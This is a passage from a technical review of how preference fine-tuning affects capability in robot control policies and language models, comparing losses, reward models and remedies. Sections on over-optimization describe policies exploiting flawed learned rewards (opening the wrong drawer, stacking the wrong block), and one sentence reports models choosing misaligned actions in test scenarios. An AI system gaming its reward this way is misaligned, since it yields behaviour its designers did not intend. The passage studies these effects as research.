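The more revealing experiment compares RoDiF with three losses from language-model research on the obstacle task. IPO keeps the reference policy but aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected options, so the loss does not reward widening it indefinitely. SimPO and CPO drop the reference policy. SimPO trains the preferred option to score above the rejected one by a set margin, while CPO adds an imitation term for the preferred examples.

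| Loss | Success, clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Preference satisfaction, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 78% | – | – | 20% |
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% | 88% |
| CPO | 76% | 77% | 78% | 69% |
| IPO | 65% | 49% | 69% | 63% |
| SimPO | 43% | 10% | 27% | 43% |

With clean labels, success ranges from 43% to 88%. The task and the preference are the same in every row, so the preference cannot explain the difference. A researcher who tried only SimPO would have reported a 35-point drop in task success, far more than chance could produce, even though another loss satisfied the same preference with no apparent drop. CPO did little harm and more than tripled preference satisfaction, although Vatsa and colleagues say it failed to steer the policy effectively.

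It is harder to tell how much the wrong labels matter. IPO did 20 points better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, and SimPO did 17 points better. Extra errors should not help, and both gaps are too large to be noise in testing, so the outcome of training probably varies a lot from run to run. RoDiF also had an advantage on this task because Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ separately for each error rate. They found that $\gamma$ should match or slightly exceed the true error rate, which someone with real human labels would have to guess. When all the labels were correct, ordinary DPO followed the preferences about as well as RoDiF.

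### When the preferred action becomes less likely

SimPO's failure with clean labels needs another explanation. Suppose a pretrained policy passes an obstacle on the left in 30% of runs, passes it on the right in 68% and hits it in 2%. People compare only left-hand and right-hand runs, and prefer the left. With $\beta = 1$, a loss without a reference policy is $-\log \sigma(\log \pi_{\text{left}} - \log \pi_{\text{right}})$. Here are two policies that training could produce:

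| | Left | Right | Collision | Loss | KL divergence from pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 30% | 68% | 2% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Policy A | 97% | 0.97% | 2.03% | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.01 | 3.3 |

Policy B nearly always crashes, and it passes on the preferred side less often than before tuning. Its loss is as low as policy A's because the loss depends only on the ratio of left to right, which is 100 to 1 for both.

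DPO's reference policy does not remove this problem. It subtracts the pretrained policy's log ratio, $\log(0.30/0.68)$, which is the same for A and B. A KL penalty computed on the tuned policy's actions would distinguish A from B, but DPO matches that penalty only at its exact optimum, when the comparisons cover every kind of action. No comparison here includes a collision, so nothing in the loss discourages collisions. The reference can still help indirectly. Because the loss measures change from the pretrained policy, pairs which that policy ranked the wrong way need a smaller change than they would without the reference.

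Training can drift towards B when the two options are similar. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, work out the condition for diffusion models that generate images, where a higher denoising error means a less probable output. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of this error for the preferred and the rejected output. A small step of size $\epsilon$ that tries to lower the first error and raise the second changes the preferred output's error by about

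$$-\epsilon\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^{\top} g_l\big).$$

If $g_l$ points the same way as $g_w$ and is twice as long, the bracket is negative and the preferred output becomes less probable. This should happen easily in robotics, where a good grasp and a bad one may differ by millimetres. In Fu and colleagues' image experiments, standard DPO with a reference model raised both errors while the gap between them kept growing. They keep the bracket from turning negative by shrinking $g_l$ when necessary.

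Language models show the same effect, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links it to pairs with similar meanings. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), it appeared even when DPO trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the preferred word's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every run. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the lost probability moves to answers unlike the training data, while *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it can also move to answers that were already likely. If a robot's lost probability returns to a familiar right-hand pass, the robot only fails to follow the preference, but if it moves to movements that nobody demonstrated, the robot may crash.

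### Robots with and without an imitation term

In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in control. They pretrained diffusion policies on simulated arm and walking tasks, then tuned them with three versions of DPO: one with no reference policy, one with the usual reference, and one with a forward KL penalty. That penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the pretrained policy's actions instead of the tuned policy's, and in practice it is an imitation loss on the original training data. A program labelled the preference pairs, and they judged alignment by success or return on the task, so the preferences should hardly conflict with the task.

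| Task | No reference policy | Usual reference policy | Imitation of the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −42% | +22% | +40% |
| Open a drawer | −74% | +7% | +47% |
| Press a button | −100% | +61% | +59% |
| Walker | −95% | −89% | +75% |
| Hopper | −98% | −34% | +65% |
| Half-cheetah | −101% | −45% | +15% |

The figures are changes relative to the policy's success or return before tuning. Without a reference, the policy lost most of its skill on five of the six tasks. With the usual reference, the policy improved on all three arm tasks, but the walking robots still lost between 34% and 89% of their return. On the two tasks where Shan and colleagues tracked probabilities, both versions learned to rank the pairs correctly while the preferred and rejected segments each became less likely. Ranking accuracy alone would therefore have made training look successful.

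Most of the successful cases include an imitation term. CPO has one and kept its success rate without a reference policy. Wu and colleagues' method also has one, but the plain DPO that ruined their packing policy did not. This makes the fourth view hard to separate from the drift view, since imitating old data is also the best-supported remedy for forgetting. The two views describe different parts of the same failure, because a loss that constrains only the ratio between two actions' probabilities lets the policy drift, even in the states that people labelled.

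### DPO for flow-matching models

DPO needs the probability of an action, which is expensive to compute for VLA models that generate actions by flow matching. Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, replaces it with a quantity that is easy to compute. Starting from random noise $x_0$ and a recorded action sequence $x_1$, the model has to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from points between them. Liu uses

$$\log \tilde{p}(x_1) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t} \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

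with four values of $t$, so a sequence counts as more probable if the model predicts its direction more accurately.

Liu reports that DPO with this substitute raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success on four groups of simulated tasks to 98.0%, 1.15 points above the developers' published figures. But when Liu tested the untuned model in the same set-up, it scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94%, the same as the tuned model, so tuning had no measured effect. The result suggests that the method does no obvious harm, but the test is weak because each score comes from only 50 trials, and even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 94%. Tuning also lasted only 500 steps with one pair per step, so the policy may have changed very little. Liu reports that the gap between preferred and rejected sequences grew, but not whether the preferred ones became more probable.

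In the same study, tuning raised OpenVLA's average from 62.8% to 73.2%, still below the 76.5% that OpenVLA's developers published for the untuned model. Liu attributes the low baseline to sampling settings that make the model's choices more random, so part of the gain may come from tuning making those choices less random.

### Rough motion

Poor training settings can also make a robot move worse. On the obstacle task with 20% of labels flipped, Vatsa and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ of 1 left the policy stuck in its old behaviour. Very small values led to aggressive updates, with rougher trajectories and collisions. A value of 0.1 worked best. The preference was the same throughout, so the roughness came from how strongly training pushed the policy towards it.

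RL can make motion rougher without any preference. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, compared two versions of OpenVLA on simulated tasks. After imitation, the average jerk of the robot's hand was 0.374 m/s³, and after RL that rewarded only success it was 0.402. They then added smoothness to the reward:

$$R(\tau) = I_{\text{success}} \cdot \Big(1 - 0.2 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\text{jerk}(t)\|\Big).$$

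A failed attempt gets no reward even if it is smooth, so the robot cannot gain reward by standing still. A successful attempt with an average jerk of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.92, and one with 0.3 gets 0.94. The RL method, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so this small difference has little effect on training when some attempts in the group fail, but a large effect when they all succeed.

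Li and colleagues report that this made motion 13.8% smoother than ordinary RL and 4.5% smoother than imitation. (The two figures do not quite fit the averages above, since a 13.8% fall from 0.402 would be about 7% below the imitation level.) Success also rose, from 84.5% to 85.6% in the original scenes and from 39.2% to 46.2% on average when the instructions, lighting, background or layout changed. In a separate test of the reward, replacing the jerk term with random noise slightly lowered average success, from 48.2% to 46.5%, so the content of the extra term seems to matter.

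The smoothness gain may be smaller than it appears, because slowing down also lowers jerk. A robot that followed the same path 5% more slowly would have 14% less jerk. Li and colleagues show one example in which ordinary RL made the robot backtrack and jitter near the object, which speed alone would not explain, but they do not report how long the attempts took.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

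A learned reward is an imperfect estimate of what people want. Light tuning mostly relies on the accurate part of that estimate, but stronger tuning pushes the policy further toward high scores, and some of the highest scores go to behaviours that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking.

Preference fine-tuning is more likely to reduce capability when there are too few labels. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tuned diffusion policies on a real robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges and place a fork gently in a bowl. Collecting 200 human rankings for one task took about a day, so they trained a reward model on 20 rankings, used it to rank 200 more pairs of runs, and applied DPO to those pairs. With an ordinary reward model, the share of tests in which the robot handled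 the fork as people wanted fell from 0.2 to 0.1. The share reached 0.4 with 60 human rankings, and 0.7 when people ranked 100 pairs directly.

Tian and colleagues' method, RAPL, reached 0.5 from the same 20 rankings. It first adjusts the vision network so that videos people regard as similar have similar internal representations, then rewards a run for resembling a preferred video. The score for the bag of chips fell from 0.4 to 0.1 after tuning with a standard vision network that lacked this adjustment. All these scores measure the preference, not task success, so the declines were in the behavior that tuning was meant to improve. With 15 tests per policy, the declines amount to a few runs and could be due to chance. The improvement from 0.2 to 0.7 with hand-ranked pairs is much clearer.

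Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, separated errors in the reward from changes to the policy. They left the policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, unchanged, had it propose $N$ possible movements at each decision, and used a simulator to pick the one with the best predicted score for safety and progress. They then added errors to this simulator, such as 10 cm of random noise in object positions. On one task, increasing $N$ from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196 but lowered their score in an accurate simulator from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never placed the frying pan safely, although it always did when they used an accurate simulator to choose its movements.

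This was an extreme case. Over all 60 tasks, choosing among 75 movements raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate simulator and to 47.0% with flawed ones. The simulator flaws removed about half of the benefit on average and made the robot worse only on some tasks. Rewards learned from people may do more harm than these flaws. Khattar and colleagues cite Bakshi and Bose (2026), who found that planning with such rewards reduced the true task return by up to 76%.

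### A reward that cannot tell two drawers apart

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful robot experiment on this problem. Its team, which is different from the one behind *RL Forgets!*, used RL to tune a diffusion policy to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a run from camera images and the instruction. Before tuning, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%.

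| Reward used in tuning | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Corrected Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The Robometer policy's success rate is 3.7 points lower than that of a policy tuned on true completion (95% interval about 0 to 7.6), and it opens the wrong drawer far more often. A test that only compared success before and after tuning would still count the Robometer policy as an improvement.

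The formula for the ideal tuned policy explains why. Robometer usually gives a low score to a robot that achieves nothing and a much higher one to a robot that opens any drawer. Suppose it scored right and wrong drawers equally, one point above other failures, with $\beta = 1$. Tuning would then multiply the odds of each against other failures by $e$. Success would rise from 17.2% to 30.4%, and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 24.9%. The usual accuracy check does not reveal the problem, because most failures are easy to tell from successes. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

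Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements would cause the same problem in a stacking task. Tuning raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked, but did not raise it in the other two. They also found a correction to the reward that needs no labels. It redraws the images from each run with every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, then scores the redrawn images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after tuning with Robometer, but only to 10.8% with the corrected version.

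These results are the best evidence for the fourth view. With the same task, starting policy and RL method, a better reward removed the damage while success rose at least as much. Drift is an unlikely explanation, because the Robometer policies ended up about as far from the initial policy as those trained on rewards without this flaw. But both learned rewards score whether the robot did its task, not whether it did it in a way someone likes, so the experiment doesn't measure the cost of a separate preference. Reward errors can also prevent success altogether. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave so many false positives on an assembly task that the predicted reward rose throughout training and the robot never completed the task.

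### Costs that remain with good labels

Some costs persist even when the labels and losses have few apparent problems. Unlike the comparison on the obstacle task, the traffic experiments by Tian and Goel kept the model and the loss fixed and changed only the preference. A program computed the rankings, so there were no careless labels. Tuning still made the traffic less realistic with some rankings, though it made it more realistic with others.

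Better labels were not enough for the boat swarm either. Team-level labels made some preferences hard to learn. Staying inside the circle was not one of them, yet success still dropped to zero when that preference had a large enough weight. Defenders of the fourth view can reply that the reward model may have been much less accurate on the unusual episodes that heavy tuning produced. That reply does not apply to the detour that Chen and colleagues' pusher had to make, because no training loss can remove it.

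Large and small drops in performance seem to have different causes. Changing the training loss or the reward has removed drops of 35 points or more, as on the obstacle task and in Shan and colleagues' walking robots. With clean labels and a suitable training loss, the remaining drop is often a few points, as on RoDiF's pushing task, and most robot studies are too small to distinguish a drop of that size from none.

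The view also risks becoming impossible to refute, since a defender can blame any remaining loss of capability on a method that nobody has improved yet. Luo and colleagues' use of true task completion suggests a way to limit this. For a preference that a program can check exactly, such as passing on the left, researchers could tune one policy on that rule together with the true task reward, and another on human labels. If only the policy tuned on human labels lost capability, the cause would be the labels or the reward model. If both policies lost the same amount, better labels would not help.

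## What language models show, and why control results differ

Most of the robot studies report that preference tuning raised task success, whereas research on language models has mostly focused on capability losses. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested for an alignment tax without preference tuning by putting a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations before each problem. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It made models of every size slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage. A year later, OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on human rankings to make InstructGPT. The model's scores fell on several public benchmarks, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared several remedies and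 got the best balance between alignment and capability by averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning.

### Recent losses in language models

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, using 43,835 human judgements of which of two answers was more helpful. They then repeated the tuning with only 5% of the comparisons, chosen either at random or by a score meant to predict damage.

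| Test | Before | All comparisons | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Average of the five | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
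| Agreement with new human preferences | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The selected data cut the average loss from 5.4 points to 0.9. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from training on less data, since a random 5% sample cut the loss to 2.1. Training on the full dataset instead of the random sample added only 0.6 points of agreement and more than doubled the loss. Selection's remaining advantage over random choice was 1.2 points, of which 1.1 came from nine of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. When Kim and colleagues tuned the same model on comparisons about harmlessness, selected and random data preserved general skill about equally well (75.9 and 75.8), but the model learned the preference better from the selected data.

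The selection score has three parts, used to avoid pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, pairs that share much vocabulary with general benchmarks, and pairs where the untuned model already strongly favours one answer. Kim and colleagues tested the third part by splitting the comparisons into fifths by risk on that measure. Training on the lowest-risk fifth reduced general skill by 0.1 points, while training on the highest-risk fifth reduced it by 3.5 points and taught the model only about half as much of the preference. Their explanation is that the model has little to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly, and a pair it ranks very wrongly requires a large change to the weights.

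The age of the data may matter as well. The dataset dates from 2022 and compares answers from much earlier models, so even the preferred answer may be worse than what Llama would have written. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, lost 2.3 points on the same helpfulness data, so the size of the loss also depends on the model.

An average can hide most of what happened to individual skills. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for work with company filings. In 378 of the 549 training comparisons, the preferred answer was long and detailed, and the rejected one was shorter, with the figures and dates removed. The other 171 paired a call to the right software tool, which was preferred, with a call to the wrong one. Yuan used a form of DPO with an added imitation term for the preferred answers, ran the training eight times, and tested three skills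 on 160 items each.

Success at extracting a company, section and date from a passage fell by 0.6 points before rounding, from 97.5% to 97.0%. Success at writing tool calls fell by 3.5 points, from 98.8% to 95.2%. Success at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30.2 points, from 93.8% to 63.6%, with the eight runs ending between 49% and 77%. The mean loss was 11 points, but no task's loss was close to that. About 11% of the final sorting answers were not valid category names, but another 26% were valid names for the wrong category, so the model had lost more than the ability to follow the required format.

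The imitation term worked as intended. The preferred answers stayed about as probable as before, and nearly all of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less probable. The model therefore avoided the failure in which DPO makes preferred answers less probable, but it still lost a skill. The imitation term covered only the preferred answers in the tuning data, none of which involved sorting. In robotics, Shan and colleagues' best version of DPO imitated the original training data instead. Yuan did not train a version without the imitation term, so it is unknown whether the loss would have been larger without it.

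Yuan also nearly reported a loss that was not real. Partway through training, the measured extraction score fell to 62% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted the two as equal, the score was 99%.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found no loss on any of the four capability tests they report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained one model with 5% of its RL data replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, and a second model for the same amount on the ordinary data alone. The first model scored 76.2% against the second's 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, 71.0% against 66.2% on competition mathematics, 30.5% against 23.4% on software engineering, and 17.6% against 16.4% on following instructions. It also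 did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users.

This design measures opportunity cost, because both models had the same amount of training, and the cost was negative. The paper gives no scores from before the training, so the on-task and off-task costs are unknown. The other 95% of the data was ordinary RL data, which presumably kept rewarding correct answers, so the experiment resembles robot studies that keep the task reward in the objective. It is less clear why conversations about honesty would add 7 points in software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues' intervals cover only variation between test questions, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gain. Outside the four tests, the tuned model did slightly worse in one respect, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%.

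### Fewer different answers

A model can keep its accuracy and still lose variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked language models the same factual questions repeatedly and measured the share of questions to which a model always gave essentially the same answer. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% afterward, but this comparison covers all of post-training, not only preference tuning. In another family of models, for which each stage is public, the share was 0.0% at the start, 1.5% after imitation training and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tulu-3, which went through both DPO and RL, so preference tuning does not have to remove much variety.

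The share of questions with a single answer depends on how answers are compared. In Liu's main test of 790 questions, it was 40% when the comparison used overlapping word pairs and 79% when it used a neural network's measure of meaning. Disagreement between repeated answers is a common warning sign of error, so that sign is lost when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The equivalent for a control policy would be losing one of its routes, such as the path around one side of the block in the pushing task.

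### Tuning without disturbing old skills

Language models also allow a more direct test of whether drift causes the losses. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) restrict each training step to changes that should preserve existing skills. They presented the method, NSPO, at ICLR 2026 in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

Take one layer of the network, with weight matrix $W$. Feed the model ordinary text about the skills to be protected, and collect the inputs that this layer receives as the columns of a matrix $K$. If tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the layer's outputs on that text become

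$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K,$$

so they stay the same whenever $\Delta K = 0$. As a small example, let $W = (2, 3)$ and suppose that old inputs always have zero as their second entry. Changing $W$ to $(2, 8)$ has no effect on the old input $(1, 0)$, which still gives 2, but it raises the output for a new input $(1, 1)$ from 5 to 10. If every layer treats the old text exactly as before, so does the whole network.

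To find the permitted changes, Niu and colleagues compute $KK^{\top}$ and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, which are the directions in which the old inputs hardly vary. They use these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$ and multiply each gradient by $\hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$, which removes the part that would affect old skills. The protection is approximate because the eigenvalues are small rather than zero, and it covers only text similar to the sample of 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code.

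Two models were tuned to refuse harmful requests and then tested for safety and general ability. W-DOOR in the table is an earlier safety-tuning method.

| Model and tuning | Harmful requests it complied with (HarmBench) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, before | 7.5% | 75.4% |
| DPO for safety | 5.7% | 62.6% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 13.8% | 81.7% |
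| DPO for safety | 18.3% | 80.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 57.9% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 82.0% |

DPO caused only a small loss on Qwen (last column), but it did not make Qwen safer on this test, so the small loss probably reflects how little the model learned. W-DOOR and NSPO made Qwen equally safe, but W-DOOR lowered its mathematics score by 24 points while NSPO did not lower it at all, so the gain in safety did not require a loss in mathematics here.

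NSPO restricts its updates, but it also differs from DPO by training with RL on the model's own answers. Niu and colleagues therefore also ran the same RL method without the restriction. Without a KL penalty, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability, while adding the penalty preserved that ability but left the model much less safe. Only the restricted updates achieved both safety and general ability, as the drift view predicts. A mild trade-off remained, since building the restriction from more examples protected general skills better but made the model less safe. The mathematics examples also came from the dataset behind the GSM8K test, so the result is weaker evidence about skills not represented in the examples.

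Cruder limits on change also help. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate avoided much of the general capability loss from imitation training on specialised subjects, though no method they tried removed the trade-off completely. Drift may not be the only source of loss, however. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of the text. The share of test scenarios in which the model chose a misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%, but average performance on seven capability benchmarks also fell by up to 4 points. These models learned the behaviour alongside everything else, so drift away from a finished model cannot explain that loss.

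### Control results side by side

The table below lists success rates from control studies that report them both before and after tuning. It leaves out policies trained on coded safety costs instead of preferences, and studies that give only relative changes or realism scores.

| Policy and preference | Before | After, main method | After, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDPP*: push a block, avoid an area | 98.0% | 90.0% | – |
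| *FDPP*: stack, centre the blocks | 88.0% | 92.0% | – |
| *FDPP*: stack, match orientation | 88.0% | 96.0% | – |
| Boat swarm: stay in the circle | 85.3% | 84.7% | – |
| Boat swarm: avoid crossing paths | 85.3% | 89.5% | – |
| Boat swarm: one pursuer per evader | 85.3% | 88.7% | – |
| *RoDiF*: avoid obstacles | 78.0% | 88.0% | CPO 76%, IPO 65%, SimPO 43% |
| *RoDiF*: push blocks | 57.7% | 52.6% | – |
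| *RoDiF*: sort blocks | 82.0% | 83.9% | – |
| *RoDiF*: align a box | 5.0% | 12.0% | – |
| *RoDiF*: stack blocks | 23.0% | 28.8% | – |
| *GRAPE*: safety | 27.5% | 37.0% | – |
| *GRAPE*: efficiency | 27.5% | 38.5% | – |
| *GRAPE*: task completion | 27.5% | 42.5% | – |
| HAPO: OpenVLA, four tasks | 40.5% | 48.0% | KTO 44.5%, TPO 41.5%, DPO 37.0% |
| HAPO: $\pi_0$-FAST, two tasks | 66% | 75% | TPO 50% |
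| *CrossVLA*: OpenVLA | 62.8% | 73.2% | – |
| *CrossVLA*: $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.0% | 98.0% | – |

With the main methods, success rose in 14 of the 18 rows, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Weaker policies gained more, with an average gain of 7.8 points in the nine rows that started below 70% and 2.5 points in the nine that started above it. Much of this difference depends on *GRAPE*, without which the first average drops to 5.8. The difference also arises partly because strong policies have less room to improve, since a policy at 98% can gain at most 2 points. However, the stacking policy that went from 88% to 96% improved far more than *GRAPE*'s completion policy when measured by the share of failures removed, which was two thirds for the stacking policy and about a fifth for *GRAPE*'s.

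Success tended to rise when the preference agreed with the task and fall when the two conflicted. It rose in every row where the labels plainly favour successful runs, such as *GRAPE*'s task completion and both HAPO rows. Two of the three falls occurred with the preferences most likely to interfere with the task, the forbidden area and the circle. But a preference is easy to label as an obstacle after seeing success fall, and none of the three falls is clearly distinguishable from chance.

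The choice of method seems to matter more than either. Where studies compared methods on the same task and preference, the best and worst differed by 45, 25 and 11 points. Changing the preference with the policy and method fixed moved success by only 4 to 6 points in *GRAPE*, the boat swarm and *FDPP*'s stacking task. The method comparisons are biased, though, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives and rarely publish a method that makes robots worse.

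The eighteen rows are also not independent, because they come from six studies and several share a starting policy. A regression of study averages on three factors (starting success, agreement and method) would have two degrees of freedom left. The factors are correlated, since *GRAPE* and HAPO combine weak starting policies with labels that reflect success. The small samples behind individual success rates are a lesser problem, because more test runs of the same policies would not separate the effects of these factors.

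### Breadth of testing

Results for robots and language models may differ because researchers test language models on many skills but test robots mainly on the task they were tuned for. If so, language models should also look better when tested only on what they were tuned for, and robots should show losses when tested on other tasks.

The first prediction holds for Kim and colleagues' Llama model, whose agreement with human preferences rose while its scores on all five general benchmarks fell. It fits Yuan's results less well. Extraction barely declined even though the tuning data did not cover it, while tool calls got worse despite 171 comparisons about them. The skill that declined most was outside the tuning data, but a skill's absence from the data was evidently not enough to cause a loss.

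For robots, the most direct example comes from ordinary training on demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on simulated tasks and tested it at six points during training. Success in familiar scenes rose almost continuously, but success in scenes with swapped objects or reworded instructions rose at first and then fell. A researcher who tested only familiar scenes would have kept training past the point where the policy handled changes best.

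Xu and colleagues also tracked how well the policy's internal activity while acting could be matched to the right written instruction. This match got worse during fine-tuning, never regained its original level, and rose and fell with success in changed scenes (a rank correlation of 0.94). Six checkpoints from one training run cannot establish that one caused the other. Their remedy, an extra training term that ties the internal activity to the meaning of the instruction, provides better evidence. On a real two-armed robot, it raised average success from 51% to 70% on familiar tasks and from 50% to 71% under changed conditions. This kind of damage therefore seems to limit performance on familiar tasks too, even though that performance would still be higher after fine-tuning than before.

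Robot tests can fail to reveal far larger losses in the underlying vision-language network. In *TwinBrainVLA*, the networks lost most of their ability to answer questions about pictures during robot training, and one lost almost all of its ability on a test of naming the objects present. Yet a policy built on the same type of network, Qwen3-VL-4B, succeeded in 55% of simulated robot tasks, close to the best rival policies. Adding a frozen copy of the original network, which the policy could use while acting, raised this to about 65%. A single network twice as large reached only 56%, so size alone does not explain the improvement. The lost understanding was apparently useful for control, even though the damage was hard to detect from the 55% success rate.

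Both studies concern training on actions, so they show that narrow tests can hide damage but not that preference tuning causes it. The closest evidence on preferences is mixed. Xia and colleagues tuned OpenVLA in altered scenes with four preference methods, then tested it in the original scenes, where success changed by between −6 and +6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results show that broad testing of language models doesn't always uncover a loss either.

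### Room to improve

Preference fine-tuning may also improve robot policies because they start out worse. If so, it should improve weak policies and degrade strong ones, in both language and control.

The results in the control table tend to fit this pattern, as does Xia and colleagues' finding that TPO helped OpenVLA but harmed the stronger $\pi_0$-FAST. But the stacking policies in *FDPP* and the obstacle policy in *RoDiF* started at 78% or more and improved, so a policy with a high starting level does not always get worse.

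Language models give a clearer counterexample. Before safety tuning, Niu and colleagues' Llama model solved only 5.7% of olympiad-level problems, 13.4% of recent programming problems and 27.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, so it had plenty of room to improve on all three. DPO for safety lowered the scores to 3.5%, 10.7% and 22.9%, a loss of between a sixth and two fifths of each score. Askell and colleagues' prompt also made their small models worse at programming, while the larger and more skilled models improved.

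A model with low starting skill therefore seems to benefit from preference fine-tuning only when the training data contains information about that skill. Comparing successful and failed grasps teaches a robot something about grasping, but comparing safe and unsafe answers does not teach a language model to solve equations, however badly it solves them. This difference in the labels may explain more of the gap between control and language results than the difference in starting skill does.

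### Task success inside the labels

People who judge robot runs often prefer the successful ones, and some studies explicitly include success as a ranking criterion. Comparisons of chatbot answers may depend on tone, length or safety, which have little connection to mathematics or programming. If this explains why results differ between robots and language models, robots should gain much less from preference fine-tuning when the labels don't reflect success, and language models should keep the skills that their labels cover.

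*GRAPE* supports the first prediction, since about two thirds of its gain depended on the success label. The control table also supports it when limited to policies that started below 70%. Among these, tuning for a style of movement in *RoDiF* changed success by an average of 2.6 points, while the *GRAPE* and HAPO policies gained 10.4. But the *RoDiF* average comes from three tasks, two of which had only 20 test runs per policy.

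Yuan's tool calls fit the second prediction surprisingly well. In each of the 171 comparisons, the good and the bad call named different tools but passed them identical arguments, such as the company's stock symbol. The labels could therefore teach the model which tool to use but not which company to choose. Over the eight runs, the tuned models got 45 tool calls wrong that the original had got right. Of these errors, 35 were wrong stock symbols and only seven were wrong tools, six of them in a single run. The tuned models mostly kept the ability to choose the right tool but lost some of the ability to supply the right arguments, which never differed within a comparison.

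There is evidence against this explanation too. The preferences used to train the boats concerned only how they moved, yet success rose under two of the three preferences. However, training kept the original task reward, so the policy still received information about success from that reward. In *RoDiF*, success rose on four of five tasks with labels about style and no task reward. Labels that reflect success are also not enough to preserve performance, since plain DPO ruined Wu and colleagues' packing policy despite such labels.

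### Errors that feed back

One reason to expect larger losses in control policies is that a robot's mistake affects the rest of the attempt. A language model answering multiple-choice questions makes one decision per question, and a mistake on one question leaves the next unchanged.

Suppose tuning adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error to every decision. A model that scored 85% on a multiple-choice exam now scores 84.9%. But a robot that succeeded in 85% of its attempts, each with 200 decisions, now succeeds in $0.85 \times 0.999^{200}$, or about 70%.

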